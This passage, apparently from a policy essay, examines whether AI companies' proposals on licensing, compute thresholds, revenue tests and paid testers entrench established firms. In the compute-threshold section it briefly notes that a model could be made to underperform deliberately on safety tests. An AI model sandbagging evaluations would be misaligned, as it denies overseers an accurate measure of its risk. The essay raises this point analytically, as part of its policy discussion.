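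OpenAI sold no models when its staff proposed compulsory private regulators or research on audits, and Anthropic sold none when Clark proposed public testing. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM would have borne more of the immediate cost of these measures. It is therefore hard to call any of the proposals contrary to the proposers' interests, except perhaps for the five Google employees who signed the 2020 report. This conclusion is weaker for OpenAI, whose staff could foresee that the company would soon have customers. Its API opened two months after the 2020 report appeared.

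Outsiders supported the ideas in every row, which weakens the claim that these ideas existed to serve companies. The outsiders were not wholly independent, though, because the field was small and its members read one another's drafts. Four of the seven publications thank Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whose main funder became an early investor in Anthropic. Comments on a draft are a very weak tie, but they make it more likely that insiders and outsiders shared assumptions that neither group questioned.

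Copyright is the clearest omission. Several researchers discussed intellectual property, but mainly as developers' secrets that needed protection. Solaiman and colleagues listed *The New York Times* among the 15 largest sources of GPT-2's training data and discussed that data as a cause of bias. The newspaper sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023. The early researchers could reasonably have considered copyright outside their subject, since the main lawsuits came later. But the 2021 Stanford survey's chapter on law covered copyright in training data, so people who looked for the issue could see it. This comparison is only suggestive, because a broad survey is more likely than a paper on audits to mention any given subject.

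### What a proper study would require

Seven papers cannot establish a funding effect. To establish one, a study would have to collect every governance proposal company researchers made over some period, and outsiders' proposals on the same subjects from the same years. It would also need to check the outsiders' grants, shares and past jobs.

Each recommendation should be assessed separately. The 2020 report contained ten, some convenient for OpenAI and some not, and a single score for the whole report would hide the difference. At least two people should judge each recommendation without knowing who wrote it, as Barnes and Bero's assessors did when rating reviews of passive smoking. Schiff and colleagues' comparison of ethics documents shows that pairs of coders can code policy texts.

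Other researchers, ideally economists, would estimate what each recommendation would have cost each company at the time. They would have to use the company's products and finances from that year, because a rule that was harmless to OpenAI in April 2020 could be expensive by the end of the summer. If 60% of company researchers' recommendations and 50% of outsiders' suited the companies, the study would need nearly 400 recommendations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many came from the same few papers.

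Another test is to compare what researchers recommended before and after they changed employers. If Clark's recommendations shifted toward Anthropic's interests after he left OpenAI, and other researchers' recommendations also shifted toward their new employers' interests, that would be better evidence of influence than a comparison of different researchers at different companies. Clark's case alone proves little, especially because the technology changed at the same time. Even a large study would miss proposals that companies never allowed their staff to publish.

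## Licensing and the argument that it protects established firms

None of those seven publications asked governments to make developers get permission before releasing a model. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, and in July a paper with several company authors said that licensing might become necessary. Critics replied that a license would protect the companies asking for it. Set out in full, their argument runs as follows:

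1. A license carries a large fixed cost, meaning one that does not depend on how much a company sells.
2. A fixed cost weighs more on a small firm than on a large one.
3. Established firms therefore gain from licensing.
4. That gain explains why their researchers support it.
5. Lawmakers should therefore reject the proposal.

The first three steps are claims about markets, which economists have studied for decades. The last two are about people's motives and what lawmakers should do, and either can be wrong even if every step before it is true.

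### Why a company might want regulation

The economic case begins with George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that the American oil industry wanted limits on imports rather than cash from the government because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the profits with existing firms. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Long-distance trucking companies needed a federal certificate, and the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while freight traffic grew and would-be truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year.

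Those agencies could turn away a competent applicant because they thought the market had enough carriers. A safety license need not work that way. States, for example, license drivers without limiting their number. An AI license modeled on the trucking certificate would protect established firms far more than one granted to every applicant who met a published standard.

Stigler also argued that large firms are limited in what they can get from the state because politicians give small firms more weight than the market does. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest received 3.8%. If AI followed the same pattern, a licensing law would probably include concessions for small developers.

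Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers attached it to him. According to an anniversary essay in ProMarket (2021), his theory has trouble explaining how regulation begins, because industries often oppose new rules. That weakness matters for AI because licensing would be a new system that companies had not yet learned to manage.

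A second line of work explains how a rule can help a company that has to obey it. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed that a firm can harm its competitors by raising their costs instead of undercutting their prices. In their model, a dominant firm faces many small competitors. If each unit costs the competitors more to produce, they sell less and the market price rises. The dominant firm profits if that price rises by more than its own average cost does.

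A license does not fit this model neatly. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional literature dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. A competitor that has already paid for a license has no reason to sell less or charge more, since serving one more customer costs it the same as before. The established firm gains only if the cost makes a competitor leave the market, keeps one from entering, or leaves one too short of money to invest. So even if licensing hurts small firms more, established firms don't necessarily gain.

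### An example with invented figures

This example uses invented figures to compare three developers with different revenues, each of which pays $10 million a year to get and keep a license.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Medium | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
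| Small | $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the small developer pays 200 times as large a share of its revenue as the large developer does, and it may have to close. But the large developer would gain little from the closure. If it took on all the small developer's customers and kept 20% of their spending as profit, it would earn an extra $10 million, the same amount its own license cost.

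Licensing would benefit established firms mainly by preventing small companies from becoming big ones. That is a serious concern in AI, where companies can grow very quickly; Anthropic, for example, had no product in 2021.

The exemption removes the small developer's burden and most of the large developer's advantage. The medium-sized company is now worst off, because it pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the large company and competes with a small one that pays nothing. The exemption also creates a cliff, since a company that grew from $490 million to $510 million in revenue would owe $10 million, half of the increase. Lawmakers could soften this by phasing the cost in or subsidizing companies just above the line.

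Another problem with an exemption based on revenue is that it would cover a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and was training a dangerous model but had nothing to sell. This is one reason many proposals base their requirements on the computing power used to train a model instead.

### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The United States has never licensed AI models, so evidence about how licensing would affect competition has to come from other rules. The best-known measurement concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on May 25, 2018. The regulation made handling personal data costlier and legally riskier. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

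In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%. AdExchanger reported in *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* that Google and Facebook benefited most. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer among advertising vendors.

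This supports the view that regulation can help large firms, but the cause is less clear. An earlier set of slides, *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020), gives two possible reasons. One is the fixed-cost argument that larger vendors have more resources for compliance. The other is that websites may prefer larger vendors because their products are better, so a website that wants fewer vendors keeps the big ones. This second effect could occur even if compliance cost the vendors nothing.

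The GDPR applied to vendors of all sizes, so it resembles the invented example without an exemption. A license for only the most capable models would be closer to the example with an exemption. The history of the GDPR is also a reason not to infer companies' motives from a law's effects. American technology companies lobbied hard to weaken the law while the EU was drafting it, and two of the largest then gained market share when it took effect.

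### What "Frontier AI Regulation" recommended

The dispute centers on *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), which defined frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper gave three reasons for regulating these models specifically: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop misuse after release, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft.

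Nine of the 24 authors had ties to AI developers. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research arm, and the ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were company employees. The first-named author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit. The paper says that authorship implied neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's employer.

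They proposed three building blocks for regulation:

- **Standards.** Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would work out what a safe developer must do.
- **Visibility.** Developers would register and report to the government, which would also protect whistleblowers.
- **Compliance.** Governments could encourage voluntary certification, give an authority the power to investigate and fine companies, or require a license to release a model and possibly to develop one.

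Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one option among several, justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. But they also advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models might be dangerous enough to regulate, so licensing could have become justified soon afterwards.

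A license to release a model would have worked somewhat like drug approval, in which the company first shows that it has met safety standards. A license to develop a model might have required protection against theft and a risk assessment before training began. The paper compared the development license to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need and the registration of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

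Anderljung and colleagues anticipated much of the entrenchment argument, writing that regulation can increase the power of established firms and that its designers should actively resist this. They warned that licensing could centralize power in the companies that held licenses, and that rules based on industry expertise could favor industry's interests. They suggested subsidies for smaller organizations, powers to stop abuses of market dominance, and waiting periods before officials could take jobs with the companies they had regulated. They also wanted detailed advice from academics and civil society before any government acted on the paper.

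These warnings are good evidence that the authors were not hiding the problem, but they are less helpful for judging how large it would be. The paper did not estimate what a license would cost or how much the subsidies would cover, so nobody could use it to fill in a table like the one above.

Some of the paper's safety standards would also have imposed burdens that have little to do with a company's size. Developers were expected to be able to withdraw a released model quickly, for example by not publishing its weights until that seemed safe, and to monitor how customers build on their models. Publishers of open-weight models can do neither, and a subsidy would not change that. Meta, a far larger company than OpenAI, released its Llama 2 model for download that same month. On this point the paper favored sellers of closed models over publishers of open-weight ones, whatever their size.

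### Altman's testimony

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, alongside Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and critic of the industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, a senator asked each of them what rules they would write if they were in charge. Altman proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also proposed independent audits and a set of tests for dangerous abilities.

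He told another senator that he wanted licenses for much more powerful systems that might come later, not for the models of the day. He also asked for leniency toward startups, independent researchers and open-source developers, saying "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google". If Congress had followed that advice, the law would have resembled the invented example with an exemption, and small firms would have paid little or nothing until they succeeded.

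Altman's answer to Senator Cory Booker, who asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the technology, was more useful to his critics. Altman saw both benefits and dangers. He said that fewer developers at the leading edge would be easier to watch, but that consumers needed a choice. Someone who believes that oversight is easier with fewer companies has a reason to accept a concentrated market, even if they also want startups to do well. That belief may be sincere, but it also serves the interests of a company that expects to be one of the few.

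Altman also said that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough to pay for health insurance. If so, he lacked the most obvious secondary interest, a financial stake in the company. But a chief executive's power and reputation also depend on the company's success, and OpenAI's investors and many of its employees did have a financial stake.

### Whether the gain explains the support

People outside the leading AI companies also wanted licensing, so the companies' financial interest may not fully explain the support for it. Anderljung and colleagues quoted a call for a licensing regime by Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They also cited a poll from January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in which 52% of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. Marcus, who told the senators not to simply trust the companies, wanted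 a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. In the same hearing, he warned that regulation could "keep out the little players".

IBM's Montgomery resisted the idea of a new agency and argued for regulating particular uses of AI, though she softened her position somewhat under questioning. IBM was an old and wealthy company that could easily have paid for a license, but it was not among the leaders in building the largest models, so it had less to gain from keeping newcomers out. Its position fits the theory that companies favor rules that suit them, but not the simpler claim that big firms favor licensing.

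Their employers' interests may still have affected company researchers. A person can believe that AI is dangerous, work for a company that would profit from licensing, and support licensing more readily because of both. Showing that the financial interest made a difference would require comparing company researchers with outsiders who were equally worried about the risks.

In an online discussion soon after the paper came out, Anderljung wrote that its main value was in bringing together a fairly broad coalition of authors from many organizations. He thought loud calls from industry for regulation, especially burdensome regulation, could be counterproductive because people might suspect ulterior motives.

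Anderljung was himself an outsider, and he said in the same comment that he wanted stricter measures than the paper contained. Both facts weaken any reading of his remark as an admission that outside authors were there to make a company proposal look respectable. He favored something like licensing for releases and ideally for training especially risky models, backed by checks on large purchases of computing power. He explained that having so many co-authors tends to weaken a paper's recommendations. That counts against the theory that company authors pushed a reluctant group toward licensing, though he did not say who had softened the text. The employers listed on a policy paper may partly reflect a decision about whose names will persuade readers, so counting affiliations is a poor way to measure who shaped it.

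### Whether lawmakers should reject the proposal

Licensing could be good policy even if the companies supported it entirely out of self-interest. Makers of smoke alarms profit from laws that require smoke alarms, and the laws still save lives. Lawmakers have to compare the harm from weaker competition with the harm that a license would prevent. The proposers' motives matter mostly where lawmakers have to take their word for something, such as how dangerous the next model will be.

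The more careful critics did make that comparison. In June 2023, a month before the paper appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on the site now called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement and that falling costs would soon put powerful models within reach of too many people to police. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models, could be trained for less than $1 million. Licensing might therefore delay the spread of powerful models by a few years at most.

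They also thought that licensing would leave too many products dependent on the same few models. A security flaw in one model could then expose thousands of products, and a job applicant rejected by one company's software might be rejected everywhere. They added that the lobbying for licenses "can be seen as regulatory capture". That label is premature under Wei and colleagues' definition, because Congress has not created a licensing agency.

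Their point about costs holds for any fixed level of ability, but the cost of building the newest models has risen. Anderljung and colleagues put it at tens of millions of dollars in 2023, when a $10 million license would have been a substantial addition. By October 2026 Anthropic had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A $10 million fee would not deter a developer that can raise money on that scale, though a long wait for approval could still hurt it badly. Even if licensing gains only a few years, that could be worthwhile if people used the time to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software before cheap models could attack it.

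*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) replied to the paper four days after it came out. Jeremy Howard runs fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, and Anderljung and colleagues had thanked him for his feedback. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. In his view, regulators who insisted on safety would end up giving the public only a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while people inside a few companies kept the full model. If AI became as powerful as Anderljung and colleagues feared, he thought that difference in power would itself be dangerous. Others would try to steal the models, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

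An exemption for small companies would not answer Howard's argument, because it does not rest on compliance costs. The paper's own remedies, competition law and wider access to low-risk systems, would not fully answer it either, because they would still leave the most capable models in a few hands.

He proposed regulating how people use AI, requiring them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and protecting targets such as chemical laboratories. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The paper answered that thieves can take a model before its release, and that companies use their models internally long before the public does. When Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights online within a week.

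The deeper disagreement is about whether a very capable model helps attackers or defenders more. Howard expected that with open access, the many people who want to protect society would outdo the few who want to harm it. Anderljung and colleagues listed the balance between attackers and defenders among their main uncertainties. Licensing would weaken society's defenses if Howard is right, but open release would help attackers whom no regulator can reach if he is wrong.

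Howard also had an interest, as he later co-founded Answer.AI, a commercial AI laboratory that benefits from freely available models. These interests do not settle whether he or the companies are right.

Howard, like Narayanan and Kapoor, said that licensing would concentrate the industry and that governments could not enforce it. These objections partly conflict, because a licensing requirement that nobody obeys cannot keep anyone out. They can both be true if honest startups obey the law while criminals and hostile governments ignore it. In that case, licensing would reduce competition without stopping the most dangerous developers, although it would still make accidents by law-abiding companies less likely.

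Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, criticized licensing from experience. The commission manages more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), he wrote that broadcast licenses were originally meant to promote competition and diverse voices as well as to prevent interference. The industry gradually got those obligations weakened or removed, and the licenses came to protect their holders. He expected the same to happen with AI licenses, and thought that open-weight models would let unlicensed developers keep operating, like pirate radio stations.

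His history is a good warning about what can happen after a licensing system starts. The comparison is weaker on competition, because a license for one station necessarily excludes any other from the same frequency in the same place, while two companies can both hold a license to release AI models.

Wheeler kept the other parts of Altman's proposal. He wanted a new federal agency and enforceable standards, both covering all AI providers instead of a handful of large ones. That could hurt small firms more. In the invented example, a $10 million cost with no exemption takes a fifth of the smallest company's revenue, whether it comes from a license or a standard. The effect would depend largely on how much it cost to meet his standards. Brookings disclosed that Google, Meta and Microsoft give it unrestricted funding. Those donors' interests differed, since Meta published its models' weights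 and Google and Microsoft mostly sold access to closed models.

Several other objections to licensing do not depend on who supports it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a powerful new regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields. It suggested incident reports and independent audits under government oversight, which would let officials learn about risks without a large increase in staff. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, concluded that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. Unlike a pill, a model can change after approval, since customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools.

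American law would also constrain a licensing agency. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection, but not enough to rule out regulation. The government would need to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because from then on an agency would have to follow fair procedures before taking that interest away.

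## Compute thresholds and who falls above the line

A law that singles out the most capable AI models has to define them. Most laws and proposals do so with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. A researcher who proposes a threshold is therefore also proposing which companies should bear the cost of complying.

The best-known threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Anderljung and colleagues suggested it as an example in an appendix to their 2023 paper, but did not definitely recommend it. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for a duty to report to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, which was still current in September 2026 according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

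### Estimating the computation

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For a language model, engineers usually estimate it with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

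Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's line but well short of 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. For 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's line.

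Developers report these inputs themselves, but we can roughly check them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the most operations it could have performed. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for its model and DeepSeek about 2.7 million. In both cases, the formula gives about 35% of the chips' maximum for standard 16-bit arithmetic, which is realistic because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

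The counting rules can matter more than the arithmetic. Multiplying by all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give a total of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold, but would include operations that never took place. Under the AI Act, the total should also include later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and developers repeat it constantly.

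The EU presumes that a model above its line poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also classify a model below the line as posing systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B is above the line and DeepSeek-V3 is below it, although DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

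### Two opposite accusations

Some critics say that compute thresholds entrench the leading companies, because those companies can afford to comply and newcomers become subject to the rules just as they begin to catch up. Others say that companies seek high thresholds to keep their own models exempt.

The two accusations predict different behavior. Leaders who want to hold back their followers should favor a threshold that the followers will soon reach, and should resist raising it as computing gets cheaper. Leaders who want to escape the rules themselves should favor a threshold above their own models and resist lowering it. Followers should oppose a threshold they are about to cross but might welcome one that covers only the leaders.

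OpenAI's largest model in July 2023 was GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimated took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above a line at 10²⁵ but below the 2023 paper's line at 10²⁶, so the paper's number fits the escape accusation better. The escape would probably have been short, however, because training computation for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer at GPT-4's level would have crossed 10²⁶ in about 14 months, and one with a tenth of GPT-4's computation in almost three years. The same line could therefore exempt the leading developers at first, then burden only them, and eventually cover their followers too.

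As computing prices fall, a fixed threshold could become a barrier to entry. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million in 2024, on an optimistic assumption about chip rental, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. If that continues, the same run will cost about $10 million in 2030, as much as a year's compliance in the invented licensing example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the 10²⁶ threshold partly because only a few companies can train such models, and only once or twice a year. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast that 81 models will have passed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10²⁵.

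Anderljung and colleagues' other suggestions fit neither accusation well. They said the compute threshold could fall by a formula as algorithms improve, which a company trying to avoid regulation would not want. They also wanted to protect small and academic developers with a clear exemption below 10²⁶ operations, which would not help a company trying to hold back competitors.

One suggestion did favor sellers of closed models, including OpenAI. Since anyone can continue training an open-weight model until it passes the line, the 2023 paper raised the possibility of minimal requirements for publishing the weights of models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less computation than the line. At two orders of magnitude, both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would have faced requirements that a closed model of the same size avoided. The suggestion addressed a real loophole, but the burden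 would have fallen entirely on OpenAI's open-weight competitors.

Proposals from outside the companies give the escape accusation some support. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only three specify how much training computation would trigger licensing or monitoring, and their thresholds, 10²² or 10²⁵ operations, are below the 2023 paper's. But their authors include campaigners for strict limits on AI, who would be expected to choose low numbers.

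The followers' behavior fits the other accusation somewhat better. Mistral, a French startup, lobbied to weaken the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and Cohere, a Canadian one, published a critique of compute thresholds. But a follower might oppose a rule simply because it was expensive or badly designed. Companies rarely say publicly which threshold they would prefer, so there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

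### The authors and their employers

The people who argued over thresholds in 2024 knew one another's work well. Lennart Heim co-wrote a paper with OpenAI researchers and then a defense of thresholds. Sara Hooker, who wrote the best-known critique, was a co-author of the 2023 paper and thanked Heim and Markus Anderljung for comments on her drafts.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Five of its 19 authors, including the first-named, worked at OpenAI. The paper also said that no university laboratory or startup would work at the scale of 10²⁶ operations, which would cost at least $100 million from a cloud provider. That was not quite right, because by Epoch AI's estimate xAI passed 10²⁶ in early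 2025, less than two years after its founding. But xAI had raised billions of dollars and could easily have afforded to file a report.

Some of the measures they explored would have constrained OpenAI more than most companies, such as giving several parties control over whether a risky training run could proceed. The authors disagreed about which measures were desirable and prescribed none. They warned that corporations might try to capture the regulator and advised reviewing thresholds at least once a year, since a threshold could become too loose or too strict. That advice is hard to reconcile with either accusation, because a review could bring a leading company back under the rules or ease the burden on companies behind it.

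Heim and Koessler worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has the same indirect tie to Anthropic as other nonprofits that Open Philanthropy has funded. They defend thresholds for a limited purpose. More computation usually means fewer errors in predicting text, which usually means greater abilities, which usually means more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so Heim and Koessler call computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. But a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model.

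They would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter, to decide which developers must report to the government and test their models. The test results would then help determine which safeguards a model needs. Tests cannot replace the filter, because they come during or after training and a developer could deliberately make a model underperform. A newcomer that crossed the threshold would have to report and test its models, but could drop precautions that proved unnecessary. This would cost money, but much less than waiting for a license.

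Heim and Koessler's plan leaves regulators to decide whether to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve. With better algorithms, a given level of ability takes less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more startups and academics can then build capable models, and a lower threshold would burden these groups.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She led the research arm of Cohere, which is much smaller than OpenAI. She wrote that no policy had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as a threshold, and that it was very hard to trace how thresholds had caught on so quickly. The 2023 paper she co-wrote had suggested 10²⁶ less than four months before the executive order, though she may not have agreed with it.

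She argued mainly that computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She argued that a fixed line works for stable quantities such as birth weight, but that the relationship between computation and performance changes too quickly. Developers could also exploit gaps in the definitions. For example, the executive order set a lower line, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological data, and a developer could avoid that line by keeping such data below half of the total.

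Hooker's evidence on small models is weaker than it looks, because the leaderboard groups models by parameters while the legal thresholds are set in operations, and a model with few parameters can still take a great deal of computation to train. Her comparison of Llama 3 8B with Falcon 180B does support her, since Falcon is weaker and took about five times as much computation. But by the same formula, Llama 3 8B took nearly twice as much as BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that she also cites as losing to a small one.

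Later events supported her more strongly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this method might make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after training to be gradual and unlikely to let a model skip generations. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing regime imposes duties based on the computation a model uses to answer questions.

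Hooker's employer, Cohere, had an interest in her argument. She names four small models as beating larger ones, and two of them, Command R and Aya 23, are Cohere's. She also warned that a single threshold could penalize multilingual models, which her laboratory built. In the same month as her essay, Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned her argument into advice for policymakers.

Her remedy fits that interest less well. She proposed extra scrutiny for the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures of risk. Cohere was probably below both existing lines, so it avoided the requirements that its larger competitors faced. Her index could select a small model with strong results, which was the kind Cohere was trying to build. The proposal would not necessarily have burdened Cohere more than its rivals, but it would have removed an exemption the company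 already had.

### Revenue tests and regulation by company

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that most AI-specific thresholds as of January 2025 used training compute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds a revenue test. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

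New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead set the threshold at $100 million in compute spending. The change helps well-funded laboratories with few customers.

Revenue tests weaken the accusation that compute thresholds protect established companies from new competitors. A startup can train a model above 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the most expensive duties until it has substantial sales. Even if those duties cost $10 million a year, they would take at most 2% of the revenue of a company above the revenue threshold. The tests do less to stop companies from escaping regulation, because a company must also train a model above 10²⁶ operations before it has any duties under SB 53, however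 high its revenue.

Anthropic is one of the few leading companies to have named a number for these tests. In July 2025 it suggested exempting smaller developers, with possible cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. California's revenue threshold is five times as high. Anthropic's lower figure would have covered more of the companies behind it, which is consistent with the accusation of freezing the field. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with the higher figure, and said that the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations was an acceptable start that might miss some powerful models.

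*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing the regulatory threshold on the company instead of the model. Its sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Neither author worked for an AI developer, and Dean Ball had joined the White House's science office when the paper appeared.

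They argue that training computation has become hard to define. Industry observers estimate that 10% to 20% of it is used after the main training run, and a legislature would have to decide whether to count failed runs or a model's learning after release. Many dangers also come from the company as a whole rather than from one model. A spy might steal an algorithm, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or dozens of small models might together do what a single large one could.

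The table applies these tests to four invented developers.

| Developer | EU line (10²⁵) | SB 53, basic duties | SB 53, full duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company: model of 4 × 10²⁵, revenue of $100 billion, AI research budget of $5 billion | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Laboratory without a product: model of 2 × 10²⁶, no revenue, budget of $2 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
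| Startup: model of 2 × 10²⁵, revenue of $50 million, budget of $80 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Efficient developer: model of 3 × 10²⁴, revenue of $600 million, budget of $300 million | No | No | No | No |

The rules burden the startup only in Europe. The spending test covers the rich company, which SB 53 does not cover at all, and the laboratory without a product, which SB 53 covers only in part. It would also burden the leading companies more than a rule about released models, because it could apply to their security, staffing and internal use of AI. A company might try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its budget among subsidiaries, but American law can already treat companies under common control as one.

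Efficient developers can fall below thresholds based on either computation or spending. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, so a strong model doesn't necessarily require a huge budget. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can also get comparable abilities with much less computation through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output. These thresholds therefore tend to burden the companies that make discoveries and spare those that copy them, which is the opposite of locking in companies' current positions.

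Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating only the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind them. If that happens, they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they say they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate everyone else.

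## Testing bodies that companies help to design or pay for

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but someone still has to test them. A company that pays the tester, helps write the tests or supplies the experts can influence the result without changing the law. Suppose a statute bans the release of any model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon. Its effect depends on which questions the testers ask, how hard they try to get past the model's safeguards, and how they score an answer that is only partly useful. A tester who wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient at every step, and legislators who read only the verdict would not notice. "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" proposed private regulators that companies would choose and pay, which would have given companies this kind of influence over them.

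### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paid testers comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required highly polluting plants to get a private audit every year. An auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

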